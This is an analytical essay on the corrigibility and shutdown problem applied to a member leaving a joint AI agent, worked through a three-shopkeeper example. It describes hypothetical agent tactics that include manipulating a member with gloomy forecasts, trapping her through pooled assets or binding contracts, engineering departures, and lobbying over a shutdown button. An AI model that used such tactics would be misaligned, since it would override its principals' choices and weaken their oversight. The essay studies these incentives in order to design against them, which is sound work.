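# Building a member's exit right into a joint AI agent's objective

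## Joint agents, leaving members and the shutdown problem

A joint agent is a single AI agent that acts for several people or organisations, its members, by pursuing a weighted combination of their goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) lists possible products of this kind, including household robots shared by a family, an assistant for a whole office team, and a security system operated jointly by several companies or states. Members may take part in person or through their own AI delegates. Exit is a member's own decision to end the agent's service to her, after which the agent works for the remaining members.

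A contract can easily grant a member the right to leave, but her departure changes how well the agent scores on its objective. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent departures that lower its score, perhaps by tying up the member's assets or showing her gloomy forecasts of life outside, and to provoke departures that raise it.

AI safety researchers know this difficulty from the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that lets its operator switch it off and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the shutdown. Most of their work assumes one operator and one switch. The versions for a departing member extend that work, which contains no proofs of them.

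### One objective for several members

For three members the joint objective is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃

Each U on the right is a member's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that member likes it, and each w is a weight. The form goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell derive it from Pareto-optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy makes one member better off without making another worse off. If the agent may also pick between policies at random, the combinations of expected utility it can reach form a convex shape, one without dents, and every point on the shape's upper edge maximises some weighted sum. So for members who share the same beliefs, choosing a Pareto-optimal policy amounts to choosing weights. If their beliefs differ, the weights must shift over time towards whoever predicts better. *Multi-Principal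 Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), where "principal" means a member, uses the simplest case, in which one robot learns what N people want by watching them work and then maximises the sum of their payoffs.

Pareto-optimality does not protect any particular member, since a policy that serves only the first member is also Pareto-optimal, as Critch (2017) pointed out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Critch's weighted-sum result also does not factor in each party's best alternative to an agreement, so it can leave someone worse off than if they had never joined. Critch treats this as a matter for the bargaining before the agent exists. An exit right keeps it open afterwards, because a member can compare her position with her alternatives at any time. Critch and Russell leave that later period to future work. Their model stops at the choice of policy, and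 they say that principals who keep some active control over the system will need a separate treatment.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Take three shopkeepers who share one purchasing agent, with equal weights of 1 and invented payoffs.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe stays | 90 | 90 | 30 | 210 |
| Chloe leaves | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

Chloe gains 10 by leaving, and Ana and Ben lose 10 each. The stay value, which is the expected value of the full joint objective if she stays, is 210. The leave value is the expected value of the objective the agent would pursue after she leaves. That objective includes only Ana and Ben, so the leave value is 160.

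Ana's and Ben's losses account for only 20 of the gap of 50. The other 30 is Chloe's old payoff, which drops out of the sum even though she is better off than before. An agent that only compares 210 with 160 therefore has an incentive to keep her from leaving that is two and a half times as large as the others' actual loss.

Changing how the agent counts payoffs can even reverse its incentive to keep Chloe. While membership is fixed, maximising the average payoff of current members leads to the same actions as maximising the total, since dividing by a constant changes no ranking. But the average is 70 with Chloe and 80 without her, so an averaging agent that can influence who belongs has a reason to drive her out. The agent could also maximise a total that still counts Chloe after she leaves. That total would be 210 if she stays and 200 if she leaves, which gives the agent a much weaker reason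 to keep her, but after she left it would be acting on behalf of someone who has asked it to stop.

When Chloe leaves, she also takes a settlement of assets, data, capacity, and release from commitments made in her name. The 80s and the 40 in the table already account for this settlement. The agent also stops counting her interests. If a deal would make Ana better off by 1 and Chloe worse off by 15, the agent counts it as a loss of 14 while Chloe is a member and as a gain of 1 once she has left.

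### The shutdown problem and its five conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its creators' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They study a toy case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The obvious objective has two branches: the normal goals if nobody presses the button, and a reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that if the shutdown reward is too small, the agent will sacrifice some of its normal goals to make a press less likely. If the reward is too large, the agent will make the same kind of sacrifice to make a press more likely, and it might even do harm on purpose so that the programmers press the button. The shopkeepers' agent has the same defect, because its two branches are worth 210 and 160,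 or 70 and 80 if it averages.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties for manipulation as a fix, because an agent that still has a reason to manipulate will search for methods that the penalty's definition misses. They want an objective that never creates the reason, and they set out five conditions for one. In the exit version, a member's notice, the signal by which she leaves, replaces the shutdown button.

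| | Shutdown (Soares and colleagues) | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button. | Honour notice: hand over the settlement, stop acting for the leaver, carry on for the rest. |
| 2 | It has no reason to prevent a press. | It has no reason to prevent notice. |
| 3 | It has no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press. | It has no reason to provoke notice. |
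| 4 | It has reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too. | Its subagents and successors honour notice too. |
| 5 | Otherwise it maximises its normal goals. | Otherwise it pursues the joint goals, including those of a member who may be about to leave. |

Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all five conditions. The best candidate they examined adds a compensating term so that the agent expects the same value whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, but it fails some of the conditions. Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presented a design with ranked objectives and a proof that the design satisfies the paper's own restatement of the five conditions.

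Other authors have shortened the list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares the 2015 account of corrigibility with a 2024 version by Elliott Thornley, which requires only that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The 2026 paper's own version requires shutdown on request "in circumstances C". That qualifier would suit exit, since members could reasonably agree that notice takes effect once the current order has cleared. However, dropping the condition on subagents would cause problems for exit. If the purchasing agent sets up a second agent to run the warehouse, and the second agent has no provision for notice, Chloe can leave while her stock stays behind.

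The second condition rules out any reason to act that comes from the effect on notice itself, but it allows actions that make notice less likely as a side effect. For example, an agent that finds Chloe a cheaper supplier makes her less inclined to leave, and nobody would object. Soares and colleagues make the same allowance for the button, since an agent might take extra care to build an obedient subagent, which might reassure the programmers. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a discount that arrives the week Chloe starts looking at alternatives could be good service or an attempt to keep her from leaving.

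Even the first condition takes work to specify. Soares and colleagues point out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through putting up a building, where stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. A member may likewise leave while joint commitments are unfinished, such as a lease or an order already on the lorry. *Synergetic Autonomous Intelligence* (2026), which describes contracts for coalitions of agents, warns that a withdrawal without a handoff can "orphan a duty". Its contracts therefore list procedures for handoff, compensation and recovery alongside exit, and they prevent old commands from having new effects after a valid exit.

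### Where exit departs from the off-switch

When an operator presses the shutdown button, the agent stops, apart from some cleanup, but the purchasing agent keeps running after Chloe gives notice. It still negotiates with the same wholesalers, it may bid against her, and it still has data on her margins unless the settlement deals with her data.

That makes her later welfare part of the problem. The 2015 model has no third stage in which the agent goes on dealing with the person who pressed the button. Chloe does face such a stage, and her right to leave is worth little if the agent can lawfully ruin her soon after she leaves.

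Chloe's exit also hurts Ana and Ben, who lose 20 between them. In the toy model, the programmers are the only party, and nobody else has a claim on the machine's work. Here Ana and Ben do have a claim, so an agent that is perfectly neutral about Chloe's departure is neutral about a real loss to two people it exists to serve. This neutrality needs a justification. The argument for neutrality about the off-switch is that the agent's goals may be wrong, so its preference for staying on deserves no trust. That argument does not automatically apply to Chloe's exit, because Ana's and Ben's losses are real even if the agent's goals are exactly right.

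### What exit is not

Several events look similar to a member's exit but require different things of the agent. In a shutdown, Chloe switches the purchasing agent off and all three shopkeepers lose it. In a dissolution, her departure ends the arrangement for everyone, and Ana and Ben must agree on a new one if they want to continue. A veto lets her block a contract with a wholesaler she distrusts while she remains a member.

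Expulsion is the case where Ana and Ben remove Chloe whether or not she wants to leave. The simulation in *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games using Agent-Based Modeling* (2020) has a move named "exit coalition" that is expulsion despite its name, because the program picks a member at random and removes it if every remaining member would gain. Under such a rule Chloe would stay even if she wanted to leave, because Ana and Ben would each lose 10 without her.

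Renegotiation keeps Chloe in the group on new terms. If the shopkeepers can transfer value, Ana and Ben might each give her 7.5, leaving Ana and Ben with 82.5 each and Chloe with 45. All three then do better than if she left. When members can pay each other freely, a bargain like this exists whenever a departure would lower the total. It may be the best outcome available, but Chloe can hardly insist on it unless she can also leave.

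### Whose command counts

People usually picture an AI agent as taking orders from one person. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition in which an agent receives its goal from "a human principal". With several principals, even simple obedience becomes ambiguous, as an online forum discussion in 2026 showed with a small vote.

Suppose five members say in turn whether their joint agent should do A or B, and their answers are AAAAB. For a single person, the natural rule is that a later instruction overrides an earlier one. An agent that applies this rule to the group does B, although four of the five members chose A. If they had spoken in the opposite order, BAAAA, it would have done A. Treating the five answers as one decision and taking the majority gives A in both cases. But the agent then has to know that the answers belong together, because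 the same sequence AAAAB from one person would probably mean she had changed her mind. The members must settle which commands to group together and how to weigh them, since the agent cannot work this out from the commands alone.

Exit needs its own rule. Under majority rule, Ana and Ben could outvote Chloe's notice two to one, so she could only ask to leave, even though leaving is her right. Her notice therefore has to count alone, and the single-person rule works well enough for deciding her own membership. If she gives notice on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday, before any settlement, she is still a member. But Ana and Ben have a stake in the size of the settlement, so letting the leaver decide everything would be as lopsided as letting the majority decide whether she may leave.

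### Existing work on exit from a joint agent

A short, non-exhaustive search found no work that writes a member's exit into a joint agent's objective. *Synergetic Autonomous Intelligence* makes exit a term of the contract and disclaims any guarantee that the coalition will be stable or fair. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) extend the shutdown literature to many agents under one human. They show that agents which would each defer to the human when alone can stop deferring as a group. This is a reason not to assume that individually safe agents will be safe together, but the result does not cover a single agent acting for several people.

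The closest treatment comes from economics. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models players who sign and cancel binding agreements. The model treats each coalition as a single rational player that maximises its members' joint payoff, which is very nearly a joint agent. Signing requires everyone's consent, while cancelling requires either everyone's or just one member's, depending on the version of the model. Heitzig finds the one-member rule realistic for countries, since most treaties have a withdrawal clause. For software agents, the paper recommends requiring everyone's consent to cancel where feasible, and suggests bonds that a leaver forfeits as one way to approximate this. Heitzig warns that the model leaves out mistakes, private information and changes in circumstances, so an agreement that is hard to leave can never become a trap. Members would most want a way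 out when these things do occur.

Cancellation in this model is also dissolution, because it ends the agreement for all its signatories. Heitzig sets aside the case in which one player withdraws and the others stay coordinated, and lists it as an open problem. One of the model's central steps is that an agreement covering everybody leaves each player better off than before it. That step does not carry over to the case where only one player withdraws. For example, Chloe gets 40 while Ana and Ben go on sharing an agent without her, which is more than the 30 she gets as a member.

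## Making the agent neutral about whether a member leaves

The simplest way to write exit into the agent's objective is to give the agent a fixed number of points if Chloe leaves. As Soares and colleagues proved for the shutdown button, the agent will give up points elsewhere to prevent her exit if that number is below one threshold (Theorem 1), and to cause her exit if it is above another (Theorem 2).

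For Chloe the thresholds are easy to work out. Give the three shopkeepers weights of one third each, instead of the earlier weights of 1, so that the stay value is 210/3 = 70. Say she has an even chance of staying, and the agent can raise it to 70% by showing her gloomy forecasts, at a cost of 2 points to the joint objective if she stays. The forecasts are worth their price if

added chance that she stays × (stay value after the forecasts − leave payoff) > original chance that she stays × cost

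With these numbers, the agent manipulates her into staying when 0.2 × (68 − leave payoff) exceeds 0.5 × 2, which happens whenever the leave payoff is below 63. If it could drive her away by losing her orders, also at a loss of two points, it would do so whenever the leave payoff is above 73. Between 63 and 73, neither trick gains more than it loses. If each trick loses only half a point, the safe range shrinks to between 68.25 and 70.75, and if the tricks lose nothing, only 70 is safe. Soares and colleagues also note that the smaller the loss from manipulation, the closer the leave payoff must be to the balancing value.

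Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, produced both effects in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, but once the public presses a button, it loses 2 for each petrol car. In any step it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. With the original payoffs, it lobbied for delay. Holtman then raised the reward for each electric car built after the press. The agent still lobbied for delay at a reward of 1.5, stopped lobbying at 2.0, and lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5.

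Even a perfectly chosen leave payoff becomes wrong when circumstances change. An agent that starts out neutral about shutdown gains a reason to prevent it if the agent wins the lottery (an example from Soares and colleagues), and a reason to bring it about if the agent suffers a loss. With a fixed leave payoff of 70, the purchasing agent would try to keep Chloe after a good contract raised the stay value to 75, and would try to get rid of her after a bad season lowered it to 60.

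### Three ways to score one departure

The purchasing agent keeps working for Ana and Ben after Chloe leaves, so it needs a full objective for that period rather than a single number, and that objective has a scale. With weights of one third, the earlier example's three ways of counting her departure become three codings.

| Objective after Chloe leaves | Leave value | Difference from the stay value of 70 |
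|---|---|---|
| Drop her term, leave Ana and Ben at one third each | 53.3 | −16.7 |
| Drop her term, rescale Ana and Ben to one half each | 80 | +10 |
| Keep her term at one third | 66.7 | −3.3 |

As before, only rescaling, which works like the average, gives the agent a reason to push Chloe out. The dropped and rescaled objectives differ only by a factor of 1.5, so they rank every possible choice in the same order, and once Chloe has left, nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour which one it has. Before she leaves, however, an agent with the dropped objective tries to keep her, while one with the rescaled objective tries to get rid of her. Soares and colleagues mention that multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of its preferences, but starts to matter once somebody combines it with another function. A programmer who keeps the weights summing to one just for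 tidiness therefore gives the agent a reason to push Chloe out. Weights of 0.4375 for Ana and Ben would bring the leave value to exactly 70, but they would be wrong again as soon as the payoffs changed.

### The compensating term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gives a way to balance the two branches without picking the right scale. The paper starts from an AI that people can blow up with a detonator if it turns on them. An ordinary AI would take control of the detonator before misbehaving. Armstrong's AI would have no reason to, because its utility function assigns equal value to an explosion and no explosion. People can make this change without understanding the AI's goals, by subtracting one of its expected utilities and adding another.

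For exit, the adjustment is

score if she leaves = leave score + (stay value − leave value)

The leave score is what the agent actually achieves under its later objective, and the bracket contains two expectations, both taken at the time she leaves. Soares and colleagues use the same bracketed term for the button and describe it as a bonus and a penalty. The bonus replaces what the agent would have earned without a press, which removes any reason to prevent one. The penalty subtracts what the agent expects to earn after a press, which removes any reason to cause one.

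With this term, the scale no longer affects the expected score for Chloe leaving. The bracket is +16.7 if the agent drops her term, −10 if it rescales and +3.3 if it keeps her term, and the expected score is 70 in each case. The same holds for any other factor, because anything that inflates the leave score also inflates the leave value that the formula subtracts.

Once Chloe has left, the bracket is a constant, so it doesn't change which wholesaler is best for Ana and Ben, and a good deal for them still raises the agent's score. Theorem 3 is the matching result for shutdown. It shows that after a press, the agent acts exactly as its shutdown goals require. Theorem 4 covers the time before a press. Of any two actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher normal value on the assumption that no press comes, so it won't give up even a little of that value to change the chance of a press.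 The gloomy forecasts now score 68 and honest service scores 70, regardless of how either affects Chloe's chance of leaving.

It follows (Theorem 5) that until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that has the normal goals and believes nobody will ever press it.

This neutrality can lead to wasteful decisions. Holtman's neutral factory agent interrupted production to build a better petrol line in the last step before the button press, although it could predict the press exactly, and it never used the line. A neutral purchasing agent might sign a lease on a warehouse for three shops the week before Chloe leaves, even though her departure is almost certain, and Ana and Ben would be left paying the rent. It may also let the exit right lose its value, because upkeep is wasted effort under a plan that assumes nobody will ever leave.

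*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extends the method to an agent that changes its goals and keeps working, which is much closer to exit than a detonation is. The agent receives its new goals, minus their expected value given the change, plus the expected value of the old goals given no change. Armstrong proves that such an agent fully pursues its old goals before the change and its new goals after it. The agent is also indifferent between possible new goals, provided that steering towards one of them does not reduce expected value under the old goals. In the shopkeepers' case, the agent would then be indifferent to whether Chloe or Ben leaves.

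Another of Armstrong's lemmas is that the agent will put off an action worth 5 points now if it would be worth 6 later, even when the agent's goals will change in the meantime and it will never take the action. For example, if an order for Chloe's shop is worth 5 points to the joint objective today and 6 next month, the agent puts the order off, even though she is leaving next week.

*Double indifference is better indifference* explains that the agent is neutral only about the changes its designers have set it up to accept, and that it will still resist any others. This limit helps members. If the designers define exit as Chloe's own notice, the agent is neutral about her leaving but has a reason to stop Ana and Ben from deleting her term without her knowledge.

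### Managing the news

Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the joint project succeeds. It pays 100 on heads and 40 on tails, so 70 on average. The agent can arrange for Chloe to leave only on tails, for example by committing itself to carry out her orders badly if the project fails.

Under Theorem 4, the agent rates this plan by its value assuming she stays. With the plan in place, she stays only on heads, so the plan scores 100. The project is no more likely to succeed than before. The agent has only arranged for every failure to coincide with her leaving, and its scoring ignores what happens when she leaves.

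Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own formula. In their example, the coin is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin scores 5, while building a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button on tails scores 10. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers press the button. They compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as a policy of managing the news. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but they leave the details to later work.

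The fix depends on which counterfactual the agent uses. Here are three rules for what the agent receives when Chloe leaves, each applied to the plan of making her leave if the coin lands tails.

| Compensation when she leaves | Heads, she stays | Tails, she leaves | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value given that she stays | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average value had she stayed, ignoring how the coin fell | 100 | 70 | 85 |
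| Value of staying, given the actual coin | 100 | 40 | 70 |

Averaging over the coin is a real counterfactual, but it still fails to make the agent neutral. If the coin lands tails, the agent swaps a project worth 40 for a payment of 70, so the plan scores 15 points more on average than leaving Chloe alone. Only the rule that uses the actual coin gives the plan a score of 70, the same as leaving her alone.

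The choice of rule also matters when good news would make Chloe leave. Suppose she plans to leave if the project succeeds, because she could then afford to run her shop alone. If the agent doesn't interfere, her plan scores 40 under the conditional rule and 55 under the average rule. The agent would therefore give up as many as 30 points under the conditional rule, or 15 under the average rule, to stop her. Under the actual-coin rule, her plan scores 70 and the agent has no reason to interfere.

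The conditional rule also makes bad gambles attractive. A venture that pays 300 with a probability of 5% and otherwise nothing is worth 15 on average, but the conditional rule scores it at 300 if Chloe leaves every time it fails. The average rule scores it at about 29 and the actual-coin rule at 15, so an agent using either would choose a safe 70 instead. More generally, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that an agent cannot robustly combine even a weak form of indifference with sane betting.

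In the shutdown example, the agent has to build an arm. A joint agent doesn't need one, because its members can read the accounts and tend to leave failing ventures anyway. Under the conditional rule, it can exploit this tendency just by taking big risks and making sure that Chloe sees the results.

The post *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* says that a causal kind of counterfactual allows "infinite improbability drives", its name for this sort of trick. A reader objects in a comment that the evidential version allows the trick and the causal version prevents it. The coin example suggests that the reader is right about the score of 100, but a causal version that only averages over the coin still lets the agent gain 15 points.

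Armstrong's 2010 paper had already avoided the worst of this by computing a separate compensating term for each group of possible worlds that share the same history up to the event. If the coin lands before Chloe gives notice, heads and tails belong to different groups, and the agent gets 40 on tails. In the example with the arm, the agent observes the coin and the press at the same time, so no earlier history separates heads from tails. Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that a longer model would need a term for every partial history.

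Another version in Armstrong's 2015 paper gives each world in which the event happens the utility of a world that is identical except that the event does not happen. This version also uses the actual coin, and it would work for an agent that is about to be destroyed. It does not suit exit, because after Chloe left, the agent would rate its choices by how good they would have been had she stayed, so it would keep working for all three shopkeepers. Exit requires the version that adds a constant to the later objective, so that Ana's and Ben's interests still decide what the agent does.

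### Corrective rewards and riggable events

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a change of goals, and a change of goals as a shutdown followed by the arrival of a different agent. On that view, a member's exit is a more general problem than shutdown, and the most useful results are about switching objectives.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out several of these results for an agent that acts over many steps. They first distinguish events by whether the agent can influence them. An event is unriggable if its probability, at every point, is the same whatever policy the agent follows, as with a fair coin toss. Otherwise it is riggable. Chloe's notice is highly riggable because she decides whether to give it partly based on how the agent treats her.

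The running example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification. It also loses 1 if a human catches it making a wrong decision at the door, but humans check only 1% of the guests. The robot can expect about 0.50 per guest if it judges honestly by looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it does the latter. A joint agent whose score depends on who is a member is in the same position, because it controls much of what decides membership.

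One repair replaces the event the agent can rig with a hypothetical one. The robot's reward then depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification, which no action at the door can change. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this does not help people who want control over the agent in the actual world. This objection is decisive for exit, because the agent would serve or drop Chloe according to what she would have done under some default policy, and her actual notice would have no effect.

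Another repair bases the robot's reward for drinks on the 1% of guests whose identification a human checks, because the robot cannot affect who they are. A similar repair for the members might have an outsider pick a few weeks at random and ask Chloe in private whether she wants to stay. But her answer would have to be free of the agent's influence, and by then the agent may have been trying to sway her for months.

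The tool that fits exit best is the corrective reward, which the agent receives once, just after its objective changes:

corrective reward = best value still available under the old objective − value the agent expects under the new one

Both terms start from what has happened so far. If the project has failed, the agent can expect only 40 under the old objective, so it gets 40. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for the old objective until the change and optimally for the new one afterwards. Their guarantee for the period before the change concerns the agent's real expectations and doesn't assume that the button stays unpressed. In a comment on someone else's draft, Holtman calls the 2017 design correct and credits Armstrong with inventing indifference methods.

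The proof assumes that the change comes at a known time, whereas a member chooses when to leave. The agent would also neither gain nor lose by deleting its corrective reward, so the reward could easily be lost. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new objective, so that the agent gains from keeping the reward. For the shopkeepers, subtracting 1% less would leave the agent expecting 70.8 from Chloe's exit if it rescales and 70.5 if it drops her term, against 70 if she stays. This gives the agent a small incentive to provoke her exit, and the size of that incentive again depends on the scale.

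### Holtman's design and the incentives it leaves

Holtman considers a button that people may press at any time. The agent earns its normal reward before the press and its new reward afterward. When the button is pressed, the agent also receives a correction equal to the normal value minus the new value, both calculated from the actual state of the world at that moment. This correction ended the lobbying in the car factory. An uncorrected agent with enough influence delayed the press for all 25 steps of the run. The corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps, allowed the press, and switched to electric cars, however much influence it had.

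The simulator also showed why the moment of valuation matters. The formula from the 2015 shutdown paper uses the value expected at the step before the press, on the condition that no press comes. That value is undefined when the agent is certain that a press is coming, because the condition then has zero probability. Armstrong had worried about this in 2010 and preferred an event like a quantum measurement, whose outcome nobody can foresee. When Holtman removed the condition but kept the valuation one step back, agents with strong influence lobbied for an early press. The nine cars they had just built counted as +18 under the old reward and −18 under the new one, so the formula gave them a bonus of 36 for work already done. A members' agreement would need to avoid the same error, because this week's orders can count twice if the agent values Chloe's exit as of last week.

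Holtman's agent is neutral about the press itself, but it may still press or disable the button for other reasons. The agent did so when this also raised car production by 1%, and left the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowered production by 1%. When neither action affected production, the agent was equally willing to press the button, disable it or leave it alone. In the exit case, a wholesaler might offer a 1% discount if all three shopkeepers sign up for three years. A neutral agent would sign to get the discount, even though this would tie Chloe in.

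Holtman protects the button by making it hard to interfere with. An operations centre regularly sends the agent permission messages signed with a secret key, and the agent treats their absence as a press of the button. A member's exit could work the same way, with her membership lapsing unless she keeps renewing it with a key that only she holds. The agent would have to steal the key to keep her in by force. It could still persuade her to renew, and the wholesaler's contract would still bind her.

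Holtman also reran the gamble with the arm, which cost nothing to build. Winning doubled a step's output to 20 cars, while losing meant no cars and a press by the arm. The uncorrected agent refused until its chance of winning reached 70%, while an agent with the 2015 formula gambled even at 30%. Holtman's agent considered only the odds, so it refused below 50%, had no preference at 50% and accepted above that. It will therefore take a favorable bet even if that could lead to a departure. If the arm costs something to build and the same bet is available without it, the agent leaves it out. The plan to make Chloe leave on tails scores 70, the same as doing nothing, so a small drawback would rule it out and a small side benefit would make the agent choose it.

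The subtraction also creates a stranger incentive. The agent calculates the new objective's value by imagining a successor that has only that objective, so it can raise its own score by building a device that would sabotage such a successor. The device would never go off in reality, because the real agent carries the combined objective, but it makes the imagined successor perform worse, so the formula subtracts less. In the simulation, this made the agent lobby for an earlier press. The shopkeepers' agent could do something similar with a contract that penalises any purchasing software written for Ana and Ben alone. Holtman fixed the flaw by valuing both branches with the real agent's objective physically in place, so such a device would have nothing to detect.

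Outsiders can also bribe the agent to give up the safeguard. Holtman's agent agreed to give up its correction for six petrol cars, though not for four, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for altering its reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that penalties this large may lead an agent to devote heavy resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with it.

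Later designs change how the agent plans without changing its payoffs. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), the agent finds the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then performs it in the real one. For exit, the altered model could be one in which Chloe never leaves. *Corrigibility Transformation* uses predictions of reward that assume the agent can block changes to its goals without giving up any reward, and reports that this yields a corrigible version of nearly any goal without loss of performance. If this method were applied to members, the agent would rate each action as if keeping Chloe required no sacrifice, so it would have no reason to give up reward to keep her.

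### When leaving is itself news

Until now the agent has known how the coin fell by the time Chloe leaves. Suppose instead that only Chloe knows, perhaps because the client confides in her, and that she leaves with probability 80% on tails and 20% on heads. Her notice is then evidence about the project, and after receiving it the agent should put the chance of tails at 80%. That makes staying worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52.

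Compensation of 52 keeps the agent neutral. The agent averages 88 when Chloe stays and 52 when she leaves. Each happens half the time, so its overall average is 70. If it instead received 70 when she left, which is what it had expected before her notice, its overall average would be 79, and it would have a reason to make sure Chloe hears bad news early and acts on it. The rule about the actual coin therefore has to cover everything her notice reveals.

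The estimate also has to be the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that where the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the calculation must use the agent's model. Suppose the members' accountant uses the published figures to set the compensation at 70, while the agent privately knows that the project has failed. The agent would then gain 30 points by driving Chloe out. In Holtman's simulations the agent's model cannot differ from the true one, because the simulated agent is all-knowing.

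The agent's next task is harder. It has to distinguish the effects of Chloe's leaving from what it merely learns from her notice. Suppose the notice leads the agent to expect that a wholesaler will withdraw a discount worth 12 points. If the wholesaler is reacting to smaller orders, the loss would not have happened had she stayed, and her staying was worth 70 points. If she is leaving because she has heard that the wholesaler is going bankrupt, the loss was coming anyway, and her staying was worth 58. An agent that mistakes the bankruptcy for an effect of her leaving gains 12 points from her exit. If it instead treats a loss caused by her leaving as one that was coming anyway, it has an equally strong reason to keep her from leaving.

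Armstrong's 2015 version offers a way around this. The signal to change goals goes to a random gate that almost always lets it through, and the agent compares the worlds where the signal gets through with the rare ones where the gate blocks it permanently. If Chloe's notice went through such a gate, she would have sent it in both kinds of world. Anything the notice is evidence of would be true in both, so nobody would need to separate that from the notice's effects.

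But the comparison is now with a world in which she tried to leave and failed. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* points out that this is an odd world, in which people try again, try to shut the AI down or panic. If a lost notice would start a quarrel that cut the joint value from 70 to 60, the agent would score 60 when Chloe gives notice and 70 when she does not, so it would again have a reason to prevent her from giving notice. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes a worse case, in which an AI manipulates people in advance so that they will not resort to bombs if its button fails. The purchasing agent might likewise start working now to ensure that Chloe could not sue if her notice were lost, even though the notice will almost certainly arrive.

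The same post on stratified indifference proposes instead comparing worlds in which people choose the old goals with worlds in which they choose the new ones. For Chloe, that means comparing leaving with deciding to stay. But her decision to stay is favorable evidence about the coin. The value given that she stays is 88 in the example, and compensating the agent at 88 is the conditional rule again. The agent needs the value of a world in which the facts that made her leave still hold but she is happy to stay. It may never observe such a world, so it has to work out the value from a causal model of why she left. She could help by giving her reasons along with her notice, but that would make leaving harder, and she may not want to explain herself to an agent that is about to work for her competitors.

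## Why a neutral agent may let the exit right lose its value

The compensating term makes the agent's expected score equal to the stay value whether or not Chloe leaves. The agent therefore has no incentive to use resources to make her departure go well.

Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues describes the problem for shutdown. A compensated agent picks an action that is better for its normal goals over one that leaves it better able to shut down properly, however small the advantage and however great the damage to shutdown. In their example, an agent starting a construction project has to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. Software that can stop the machines safely on command takes a little longer to write. The agent won't spend the extra time, even if leaving the machinery running would be very bad by the standard of its shutdown goals.

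The punishment has no effect because the compensation cancels it. Suppose an action adds 1 to the stay value and subtracts 50 from the leave value. If Chloe leaves, the agent scores 50 less under its later objective, but its compensation grows by 51, so it still gains 1.

Soares and colleagues think this flaw is harder to fix than managing the news. Using the actual coin changes how the agent calculates the stay value, but the leave value still cancels. They also say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the flaw but produces an agent that acts on false beliefs. It is doubtful that this version avoids the flaw, because the formula in *indifference utility functions* relies on the same comparison with a blocked signal as the random gate, and the value of the new goals cancels there too. Armstrong's post *Corrigibility thoughts I* says that indifferent agents don't create corrigible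 subagents.

### Pooled assets and a supplier's contract

Two invented cases show what this means for Chloe. As before, the weights are one third each, the stay value is 70, and Chloe gets 30 if she stays and 40 if she leaves.

In one case, the agent can merge the three shops' stock, cash and customer records into a single fund. This adds 1 to each shopkeeper's payoff while everyone stays, but nobody can split the fund again, so Chloe would get nothing if she left. In the other case, a supplier offers to pay each shop 1 for as long as all three stay, but would charge anyone who leaves 50.

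| | Stay value | Chloe's payoff if she stays | Chloe's payoff if she leaves | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 30 | 40 | Leaves |
| Pooled assets | 71 | 31 | 0 | Stays |
| Supplier's contract | 71 | 31 | −10 | Stays |

The agent pools the assets in the first case and signs the contract in the second, because 71 is more than 70. In both cases, Chloe stays when she would otherwise have left.

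The agent pools because pooling raises the stay value to 71. Her chance of leaving plays no part in the calculation. The agent would still pool if doing so also raised her settlement to 60 and made her even keener to leave, and it would refuse if pooling trapped her but lowered the stay value to 69.9. Pooling therefore prevents notice even though the agent meets the condition that it must have no reason to prevent it.

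Hudson acknowledges in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an AI can prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect. The paper's method scores each action as if the agent would refuse any change to its goals, so it too would give pooling a score of 71. Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel for changes always lowers the agent's score at least a little, but here pooling disrupts Chloe's exit and raises the score.

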